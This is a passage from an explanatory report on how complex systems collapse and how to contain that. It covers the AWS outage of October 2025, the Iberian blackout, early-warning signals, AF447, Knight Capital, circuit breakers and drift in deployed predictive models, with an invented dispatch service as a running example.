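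Once the system has failed, lowering stress to 0.30, or even to zero, does not restore it, because the failed state still exists. That state disappears only when *s* falls below −0.385, when conditions are much better than those in which the system originally worked. A temporary push can instead carry the system back over the ridge. At zero stress, the push must move *x* from −1 to just above 0, after which the system recovers by itself. Schweitzer describes the same asymmetry in societies and economies, where a failed state performs badly but is fairly stable, and leaving it takes extra resources. The feedback that sped up the collapse can then speed up the recovery, so he recommends pushing early, before the downward trend sets in.

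### Overload that outlasts its cause

Computer systems can get stuck in this way when users repeat unanswered requests. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 new ones. Each user's program waits ten seconds for an answer, then tries again, up to twice. If a fault stops the server for one minute, about 12,000 requests pile up, including the retries. When the server restarts, it takes them in order and works at full capacity, but by the time it reaches each request, the program that sent it has stopped waiting. Every new request also times out and is sent twice more, so 240 requests a second arrive and the queue keeps growing.

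The fault is over, and 80 new requests a second is a load that the server carried easily before. It is now stuck, and what it would take to free it depends on the retry rule:

| Retry rule | Requests per second while everything times out | New requests per second at which the queue starts to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 80 | Below 100 |
| One retry | 160 | Below 50 |
| Two retries | 240 | Below 33 |
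| Retries capped at 10% of new requests | 88 | Below 91 |

With the cap, the queue would clear in about seven minutes. The server could also refuse any request it cannot answer within ten seconds. If refusing a request took almost no processing time, the server would then do only useful work, answering 100 requests a second while 80 new ones arrived.

The invented dispatch service has the same weakness. After a four-hour outage, it has 80 calls waiting. It normally receives 50 calls an hour and can handle 60, so it should clear the backlog in eight hours. But if one caller in five calls again, and each repeat takes as long as a new call, 60 calls arrive every hour and the backlog never clears. If call-takers could recognise repeat calls in a few seconds, the service would regain most of the lost capacity.

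Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a self-sustaining overload on 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, in the program that maintains the network addresses of a widely used database. AWS ran three independent copies of this program for resilience. One copy, running late, replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no addresses. Engineers restored them at 2:25 am.

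By then, the fault had spread to the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This manager uses the database to renew a temporary lease on each server every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and acknowledges that it had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. In terms of the fold equation, they reduced the stress and pushed the system back over the ridge. All the leases were in place by 5:28.

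The backlog then moved to the system that connects new servers to the network, which did not catch up until 10:36. New servers that were not yet properly connected failed automatic health checks, although they and the equipment behind them were often working properly. The checks repeatedly removed and restored them. This work slowed the checking system and set off an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 so that healthy equipment could return. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, after fourteen and a half hours, and more than 80 percent of that time came after engineers had fixed the original fault. AWS gives no request volumes, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the load exceeded capacity.

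### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A cascading failure blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout and published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing on its findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

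Alternating-current grids carry active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment and affects the voltage. If the grid produces more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, voltage rises. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce a surplus of reactive power, which generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb.

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two separate episodes. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines, cutting the flow from Spain to France and switching the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed level of power. These steps worked, but they also left the lines less heavily loaded and raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range at 12:32, when the final sequence began:

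| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia slips out of step with the rest of Europe |
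| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of the last link.

Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When the plants reduced output, they therefore absorbed less just as voltage was rising. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) puts the lost absorption at about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. Once they disconnected, voltage rose elsewhere and more plants reached their limits and disconnected, which reduced absorption further.

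Albustami and Taha measure this spread with a ratio. They divide the voltage rise that one trip causes at another plant by the margin left before that plant's protective relay disconnects it. For a relay with no delay, a ratio of 1 or more means the second plant trips too. If a plant has a margin of 5 kilovolts (kV) and a trip elsewhere raises its voltage by 4 kV, the ratio is 0.8 and the plant stays connected. Its margin is now only 1 kV, so another rise of 4 kV gives a ratio of 4. A grid that survives one trip can therefore be far more likely to fail at the next, and the constant *R* in the cascade formula does not capture this change.

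Spain's voltage margins were small from the start. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV in transient conditions, against 420 kV under the harmonised European range. Yet generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some had relays set to trip below the required level, and some relays lacked the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Control room staff could also be watching a different voltage from the one that tripped a relay. Modern Power Systems reported that the transmission side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit, when a relay on the lower-voltage side tripped.

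Spain had more shunt reactors available to absorb reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and had to reconnect them by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have helped. Several conventional power stations, which were supposed to provide this support, had matched their required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time that morning.

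### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding is designed to stop a fall in frequency. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down, and frequency falls. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand match. In Spain's blackout on 28 April, frequency did not fall until 12:33:19, after the country had lost about 2,500 MW of generation to overvoltage. Load shedding then worked as designed, but disconnecting customers does not absorb reactive power, and it takes load off the lines, which tends to raise voltage. PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout* reports that Spain's energy ministry concluded load shedding may have added to the surge.

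The loss of generation was not extraordinary. Rouco (2026) notes in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that Spanish rules require the system to withstand a sudden loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit. The grid was protected against losing that much power, but not against losing voltage control along with it. The panel's simulations indicate that heavier spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

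The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability, but others have assigned blame. The Spanish ministry faulted conventional power stations for failing to control voltage. Rouco blames a shortage of such stations running in the south and centre. He estimates that the grid near Seville could lose 1,268 MW of generation before voltage became uncontrollable, and the third group of trips exceeded that margin. With five gas-fired units running in Andalusia, as there were two days later, the margin would have been 2,758 MW. If operators had reversed their line and reactor switching from the previous half hour, it would have been 2,964 MW. Two large Spanish power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned Rouco's study and supplied its data, which is a reason to be cautious about where he places the blame. Reversing the switching would also have had a drawback, since much of it had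 served to calm the swings.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that plant owners had no fault records for some of the early trips, and that many clocks were not synchronised well enough to put events in exact order. How much blame each early trip deserves may therefore never be settled, though the overvoltage explanation does not depend on these records.

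### Restoration and recommendations

Operators restored the grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco and by trying to start selected power stations without any outside supply, known as a black start. Several Spanish areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, failed to do this and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Two Portuguese plants started successfully, and a link from Spain joined them at 6:36 pm. Portugal's grid was complete again at 12:22 am and Spain's transmission network at about 4:00 am. By 7:00 am, Spain had restored 99.95 percent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the national grid operator. Voice communication failures at local network companies and power stations slowed the work, a real case of the mutual dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled.

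The panel's main recommendations follow from the weaknesses it found:

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants absorbed reactive power without regard to voltage | Switch plants to automatic voltage control wherever possible |
| Staff connected shunt reactors by hand | Automate the reactors |
| The grid ran close to the voltage at which plants disconnect | Keep Spain's 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV |
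| Relays disconnected plants too early | Check relay settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days |
| Rooftop solar panels disconnected at high voltage | Require small solar systems to ride through it |
| Defence plans responded mainly to frequency | Add responses to fast changes in voltage |
| Load shedding can disconnect solar panels along with customers | Design schemes that take local generation into account |
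| Some black starts failed | Hold realistic tests at least every three years |
| Telephones failed | Give operators and key plants 24 hours of independent communications |

All of this can be done with existing technology, but the recommendations are voluntary. The panel considered the causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe and amended two recommendations from the investigation of that incident to cover rapid overvoltage. The problem extends beyond Spain. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

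### Slowing and containing a collapse

Under the cascade formula, designers can lower *R* by removing links or by making each link less likely to pass on a failure. If a part has ten links and passes a failure along each with a probability of 9 percent, *R* is 0.9 and the average cascade has ten failures. Removing two links cuts the average to 3.6. Halving the probability on every link, for instance with wider safety margins for each part, cuts it to 1.8. Wider margins are often the better choice, because links also let parts support one another. Rouco reports that about 35 percent of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was out of service at 9:00 on the morning of the blackout, mostly because operators had disconnected lines to keep the voltage down. He argues that having fewer lines in service made the network more prone to power swings. When operators reconnected lines to reduce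 the swings, the voltage rose again.

If each failure causes more than one further failure on average (*R* > 1), only the number of connected parts limits the damage, so designers need to limit the size of connected systems and include breaking points where parts can disconnect. When the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, relays opened the lines to France, and most of Europe had no significant disturbance. Inside Spain, relays made matters worse because each one protected its own plant by disconnecting it, which removed reactive power absorption that neighbouring plants needed. A household fuse is safe because the rest of the house does not need the faulty appliance. Before installing a breaking point, designers should work out what the part behind it contributes to the rest of the system.

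Added friction gives people and slower controls time to act, as trading halts do in markets. Limits on how fast plants can change their output would have slowed the voltage rise in Spain. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. The friction has to slow the damage without delaying the remedy. For example, a delay on a plant's relay keeps a harmless spike from disconnecting the plant. In Spain, reactors that could have lowered the voltage had to be connected by hand, and the delay let the voltage rise out of control.

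Load shedding works when excess load is causing the problem. AWS's engineers shed work from a queue that was growing because of that work, and the system recovered. In Spain, the problem was a surplus of reactive power, which shedding load did not address. Systems that can have both problems need a rule for distinguishing them, based on the right measurements. In Spain, these would have been voltage as well as frequency. For overloads, AWS plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, which would act before a backlog becomes self-sustaining. Limiting retries on the users' side serves the same purpose.

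Automatic defences can also miss a failure that takes an unexpected form. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account database if the database failed to respond. During the October outage the database did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

The invented dispatch service could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose it automatically passes unanswered calls to the control room in the next region. This works well during a local software fault, because the neighbour's staff are no busier than usual. In a heatwave that covers both regions, the transferred calls could overload the neighbour, whose own callers would start to redial. Managers should cap the transfers at the neighbour's spare capacity and stop them when its queue begins to grow.

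## Detecting trouble and stopping it in time

Slowing a collapse helps only if someone uses the extra time to stop it. For a response to work,

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The Iberian cascade took 27 seconds, too little for any control room to respond by hand. Most services can fail both quickly and slowly, so designers have to apply the condition to each failure separately. For the invented ambulance dispatch service, with invented times, the result might look like this:

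| Failure in the invented service | Time available | Time people need | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stops | 20 minutes, after which the list of crews is too old to copy | 15 minutes | The duty manager orders the switch to paper |
| Repeat calls build into a backlog that sustains itself | 2 hours | 30 minutes | The duty manager calls in staff and has them merge repeat calls |
| The software sends a crew that already has a patient to a cardiac arrest | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | If the crew does not confirm within 30 seconds, the software tries the next vehicle and alerts a dispatcher |
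| A faulty update starts overwriting the list of crews | 1 minute | 10 minutes | The software halts the update and keeps the last good copy |

The last two responses have to be automatic. The first can stay with the duty manager, but the 15 minutes available allow two minutes to notice the problem, five to decide, and eight to hand out the cards and brief the crews, with none to spare. If the alarm goes to an inbox that nobody reads for ten minutes, the switch comes too late. Managers should therefore fill in the third column with times from a bad night, since an average would not show the occasions when the response fails.

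### Early-warning signals

Seeing a systemic shift coming would give people much more time to respond. Some researchers look for signs of one in a system's ordinary fluctuations. Near a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Each measurement then still contains much of the previous disturbance, so successive measurements become more alike, or more autocorrelated. New disturbances also add to old ones that have not faded, which increases the variance, or the spread of the values. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) describes critical slowing down as the mechanism that most early-warning methods try to detect.

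The fold equation, d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *s*, shows how large the effect can be. A small disturbance to the working state fades at the rate *k* = 3*x*² − 1. If small random shocks keep arriving, the variance of *x* is proportional to 1/*k*, and the correlation between measurements of *x* one unit of time apart is e^−*k*^.

| Stress *s* | Working state *x* | Recovery rate *k* | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to no stress |
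|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The variance grows tenfold as stress rises to 0.38. An analyst could in principle notice the increase without knowing the equation, so the method appeals to people who manage systems they cannot model.

The signals have appeared in controlled experiments. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of where the method applies, cites two of the best known. In one, laboratory populations of water fleas in a deteriorating environment showed the signals several generations before the tipping point. In the other, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected signals more than a year before its food web finished changing. Forecasting an unplanned collapse is harder, because both teams pushed a system slowly towards a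 shift they expected and could compare it with an undisturbed population or lake.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell failing beehives from healthy ones using temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in 2018 in ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but similar trends appeared in healthy ones. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

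| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives give only 25 pairs to compare, and each hive is in five of them, so one unusual hive could move a score by as much as 0.2. Temperature is also a poor stand-in for the number of bees. The simplest indicator did best, but the study therefore doesn't show that the signals are useless for bees. Short records were another obstacle. In the team's simulations, a year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, and in a 10,000-day record the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant.

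A sudden shock can also tip a healthy system into another state with no gradual change beforehand to detect. In systems with many variables, the measured variable may not reflect the slowdown, so *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns that an unchanged indicator does not mean a system is safe. Indicators can also give false alarms. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that changing, correlated noise can raise both variance and autocorrelation in a system without a tipping point. A single event such as a severe drought can raise variance alone, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that both indicators agree.

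Early warning signals can look more reliable than they are when researchers test them only on famous collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs tended to show the warning patterns too. A system that collapses by chance has to drift far from its normal state first, and the drift looks like a trend. Researchers therefore need to include comparable systems that survived.

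### What an uncertain alarm justifies

Suppose an indicator catches 90 percent of systemic shifts and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. If a shift happens once in 500 weeks, the indicator will produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 499 × 0.05 ≈ 25 false ones over that time. The chance that any given alarm is correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 24.95) ≈ 3.5 percent

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a shift that week from 0.2 percent to 3.5 percent. But a response is worth making only if its expense and disruption amount to less than 3.5 percent of the loss it would prevent in a real shift. In the invented dispatch service, printing a fresh list of crews and putting an extra dispatcher on standby would easily pass this test, but switching to paper for four hours would fail it because each switch causes 480 call-hours of delay. Switching after all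 26 alarms would cause about 12,400 call-hours of delay over nearly ten years, to prepare for a single shift. Such an alarm justifies closer monitoring and cheap preparations that staff can reverse, but not a shutdown.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the remaining shifts. If an indicator caught every shift, still only 3.9 percent of its alarms would be correct, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.5 percent of weeks would make 27 percent correct. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) reports a method that gave no false alarms in 100 simulated runs in which the variance rose without a tipping point. This is promising, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would pass the same test about one time in 20. At 3 percent a week, only about 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. Frequent false alarms also do harm because,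 as Schweitzer points out, people respond less to a warning the more often they hear it.

### When people take over from machines

For most services, direct measurements such as queue length are more useful than early-warning statistics. Someone still has to act on these measurements, and in an automated system that person may have spent hours watching a machine do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. This arrangement is weak because operators' skills fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

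Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. To take over, operators also need to understand what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so. The fault may also have gone unnoticed because the automation compensated for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of failures. Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, but an accident 26 years later fitted it closely.

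On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings disagreed. The captain was resting, so two copilots were in the cockpit. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, gives the following sequence:

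| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 30 seconds | The airspeed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot increases thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
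| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. Neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The warning's design added to the confusion. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

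Detection was almost instant, but the crew had less than a minute to understand the problem before the aircraft left its safe flight limits. The BEA found that the safety model relied on crews to steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, and that both steps could fail together. Crews in earlier airspeed failures had also often doubted the stall warning, so the difficulty was not unique to these pilots.

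A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, but an appeal court convicted both in May 2026. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. The conviction is not final, since Airbus (2026) has said it will appeal.

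In *Resilience-oriented Design*, a guide that uses flight 447 as its case study, Zonnenshain and Harel argue that if a warning has only one proper response, the machine can carry it out. That is reasonable when the machine has good measurements. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor reading. Flight 447 had three sources of airspeed, and all of them failed for the same reason. Automating the response therefore requires a check on the sensors that does not share their weaknesses.

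Bainbridge based the choice between manual and automatic responses on the time available. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, however expensive. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures between these speeds, operators can learn a few actions well enough to perform them immediately and gain time to think, but this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

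### Knight Capital

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Its staff had warnings and could see losses building, but they had no automatic stop and no rule for when to disconnect. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

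The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code that reused the old code's activation flag. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a second person to check.

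When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Several things kept people from stopping it:

- An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
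- Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, which held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from.
- The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.
- Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old code too.

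The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and each minute of delay cost about $10 million. At the average rate at which the positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic limit a hundred times higher, set to avoid interrupting ordinary business, would still have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half.

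The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but the company fixed only the system involved and did not review its controls more broadly. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

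### Trading halts

Stock markets use circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops 7 percent below its previous close, pause again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. A pause gives investors time to check the news and look for bargains. But circuit breakers can also create what economists call the magnet effect, in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell while they still can, bringing the halt closer.

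China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with the magnet effect. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when prices reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of the pause ending. Regulators then suspended the rule. With the two limits so close together, anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell immediately. But share prices were already falling for other reasons, so it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much selling the rule caused.

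In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, US markets reached the 7 percent limit that triggers a trading halt on four days, but never reached the next limit of 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Nobody can observe how prices would have moved without them, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample. Still, US investors had much more room before the next limit than Chinese investors did in 2016. Designers who set several limits would be wise to space them widely.

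### Stopping or continuing in reduced form

Knight could have disconnected its router without much harm, because its customers' orders could have waited or gone elsewhere. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an ambulance service cannot stop answering calls. Operators of such systems need a way to shut off the dangerous function while keeping the essential ones running. The invented dispatch service, for example, could stop the software from assigning vehicles and switch to paper.

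The stop can trigger more readily if staff can reverse it quickly. A false stop that puts the invented service on paper for 15 minutes adds five calls to the queue, which clears half an hour after the software restarts. The total delay is just under two call-hours, while a four-hour stop causes 256 times as much. The service can therefore accept occasional false stops if someone can check the software and restart it within minutes. If a restart takes hours, the stop needs a higher threshold or stronger evidence. Even with quick restarts, stops should not be very frequent, because staff could lose a call each time they switch between software and paper.

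A stop should also work independently of whatever it controls. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. In the invented service, a separate computer could compare the number of crews the software sends out with the number of calls, and cut the software's link to the vehicle screens if the two diverge. The screens should then show clearly that the software has stopped, because a frozen map that looks normal would be dangerous. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. The separate computer should also keep the last reliable list of crews so that dispatchers have something to copy.

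Automatic stops cover only failures that someone foresaw, so people also need the authority to stop the system. That authority should belong to whoever is likely to see the danger first, because asking for permission delays the decision. In the invented service, any dispatcher could halt automatic assignments, but only the duty manager could restart them or extend the paper system beyond 15 minutes.

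Everyone also has to know who is in charge. The captain of flight 447 left the cockpit without formally naming his replacement. During the stall, one copilot took over the controls, and the other took them back almost immediately without saying so. The duty manager in the invented service should name a deputy before leaving the room, even for a short break. Managers should not punish a dispatcher for a false stop made in good faith, or the next one may wait too long to be certain.

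## Running systems that act on data and models

A dispatcher can halt a failure only if someone notices it. A service that acts on predictions can fail while monitoring shows every machine working normally. Suppose the software in the hypothetical dispatch service starts ranking some strokes as non-urgent. The servers are running, crews confirm their assignments and the queue is short. The evidence of the error is in hospital records, which the service receives weeks later.

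Such failures can develop when conditions change and the data behind a model no longer reflects them, when the service's own decisions distort that data, or when many organisations rely on one model and share its errors. A rule can also be wrong from the start, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the world or the data that makes a model's outputs less accurate than when its developers tested it. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, looked for it in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The score ranks patients by their chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Its developers trained it on 2016 records, and it went into use in January 2019. The researchers applied the same formula to each December's patients from 2016 to 2020, about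 5.5 million a year. They counted the top tenth as high risk and checked what had happened to everyone by the following March. Their figures give these results:

| Scores from December | Patients who went into hospital or died | Share of these whom the score had flagged | Share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
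| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The researchers estimate that the change from 2016 to 2020 added 18,288 false positives. But the score still caught about half of the patients it was meant to find. There were simply fewer of them. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, the share of correct flags equals

share caught × share of patients affected / 0.10

If the score catches 48 percent of affected patients, the share of flagged patients who are affected falls from about 18 to 14 percent when the share of all patients who are affected falls from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. The score still ranked patients about as well as before, but a flag no longer corresponded to the same level of risk. This may be why retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted most, such as telehealth use, did not help.

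The study linked the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic and found no significant drift before it. But about two thirds of the drop appears in the December 2019 scores, whose follow-up ended in March 2020. The pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks of that period, so something else probably contributed.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance it had shown in testing. Calibration often worsened before the ranking of patients by risk did. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20 percent risk, about 20 percent have the outcome. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. Missing and late inputs gave early warning, while checks against outcomes lagged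 because the outcomes took time to reach the records. The study covered only four systems at one organisation, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

Some models keep performing well over time. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, which studied a tool for managing blood cultures, found no drift over the year from October 2021, although treatment protocols kept changing and the developers had trained the tool without COVID-19 cases. But a year may be too short to judge. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four models for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable at one year.

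### Decisions that change the data

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the route gets congested. Researchers call this performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data comes from a fixed source. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the theory of performative prediction lets the chosen model influence that source. If *D*(*m*) is the data produced while a service uses model *m*, then *m* is performatively stable when no other model fits *D*(*m*) better, so retraining would leave *m* unchanged.

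A stable model, one that stays accurate when people act on its predictions, may not exist. Suppose that in the invented dispatch service, 20 percent of callers with one kind of chest pain deteriorate if the ambulance is slow, and 5 percent if it is fast. The software requests a fast ambulance when it predicts a risk of at least 10 percent. Records from before the software show a risk of 20 percent, so in the first year these callers get fast ambulances and only 5 percent deteriorate. Engineers then retrain the model on that year's records. The new model rates these callers as low risk, so they get slow ambulances and 20 percent deteriorate. Each model is wrong once in use because its predictions change which ambulances the callers get.

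*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however much the predictions affect the outcome, but shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the invented service, the software could give all these callers a risk of about 10 percent, with a random third just below the threshold. About 10 percent would then deteriorate, since ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 20 = 10. The forecasts would be accurate, but a third of these callers would get a slow ambulance for no medical reason.

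Dispatchers need to know a caller's risk *if the ambulance is slow*. The service therefore has to record which response each caller received, and analysts have to estimate that risk separately. They could study callers who waited because no vehicle was free, though nights when that happens may differ in other ways. Intensive care has a similar problem. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a simulation based on 130,000 admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made the model less accurate over time.

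### Many organisations, one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will fail together when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when conditions stay the same.

In one model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm either uses its own evaluators or buys a ranking from a common supplier. The supplier's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms. The theorem is that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither bought it.

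A small invented case shows how. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own evaluators put the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
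|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
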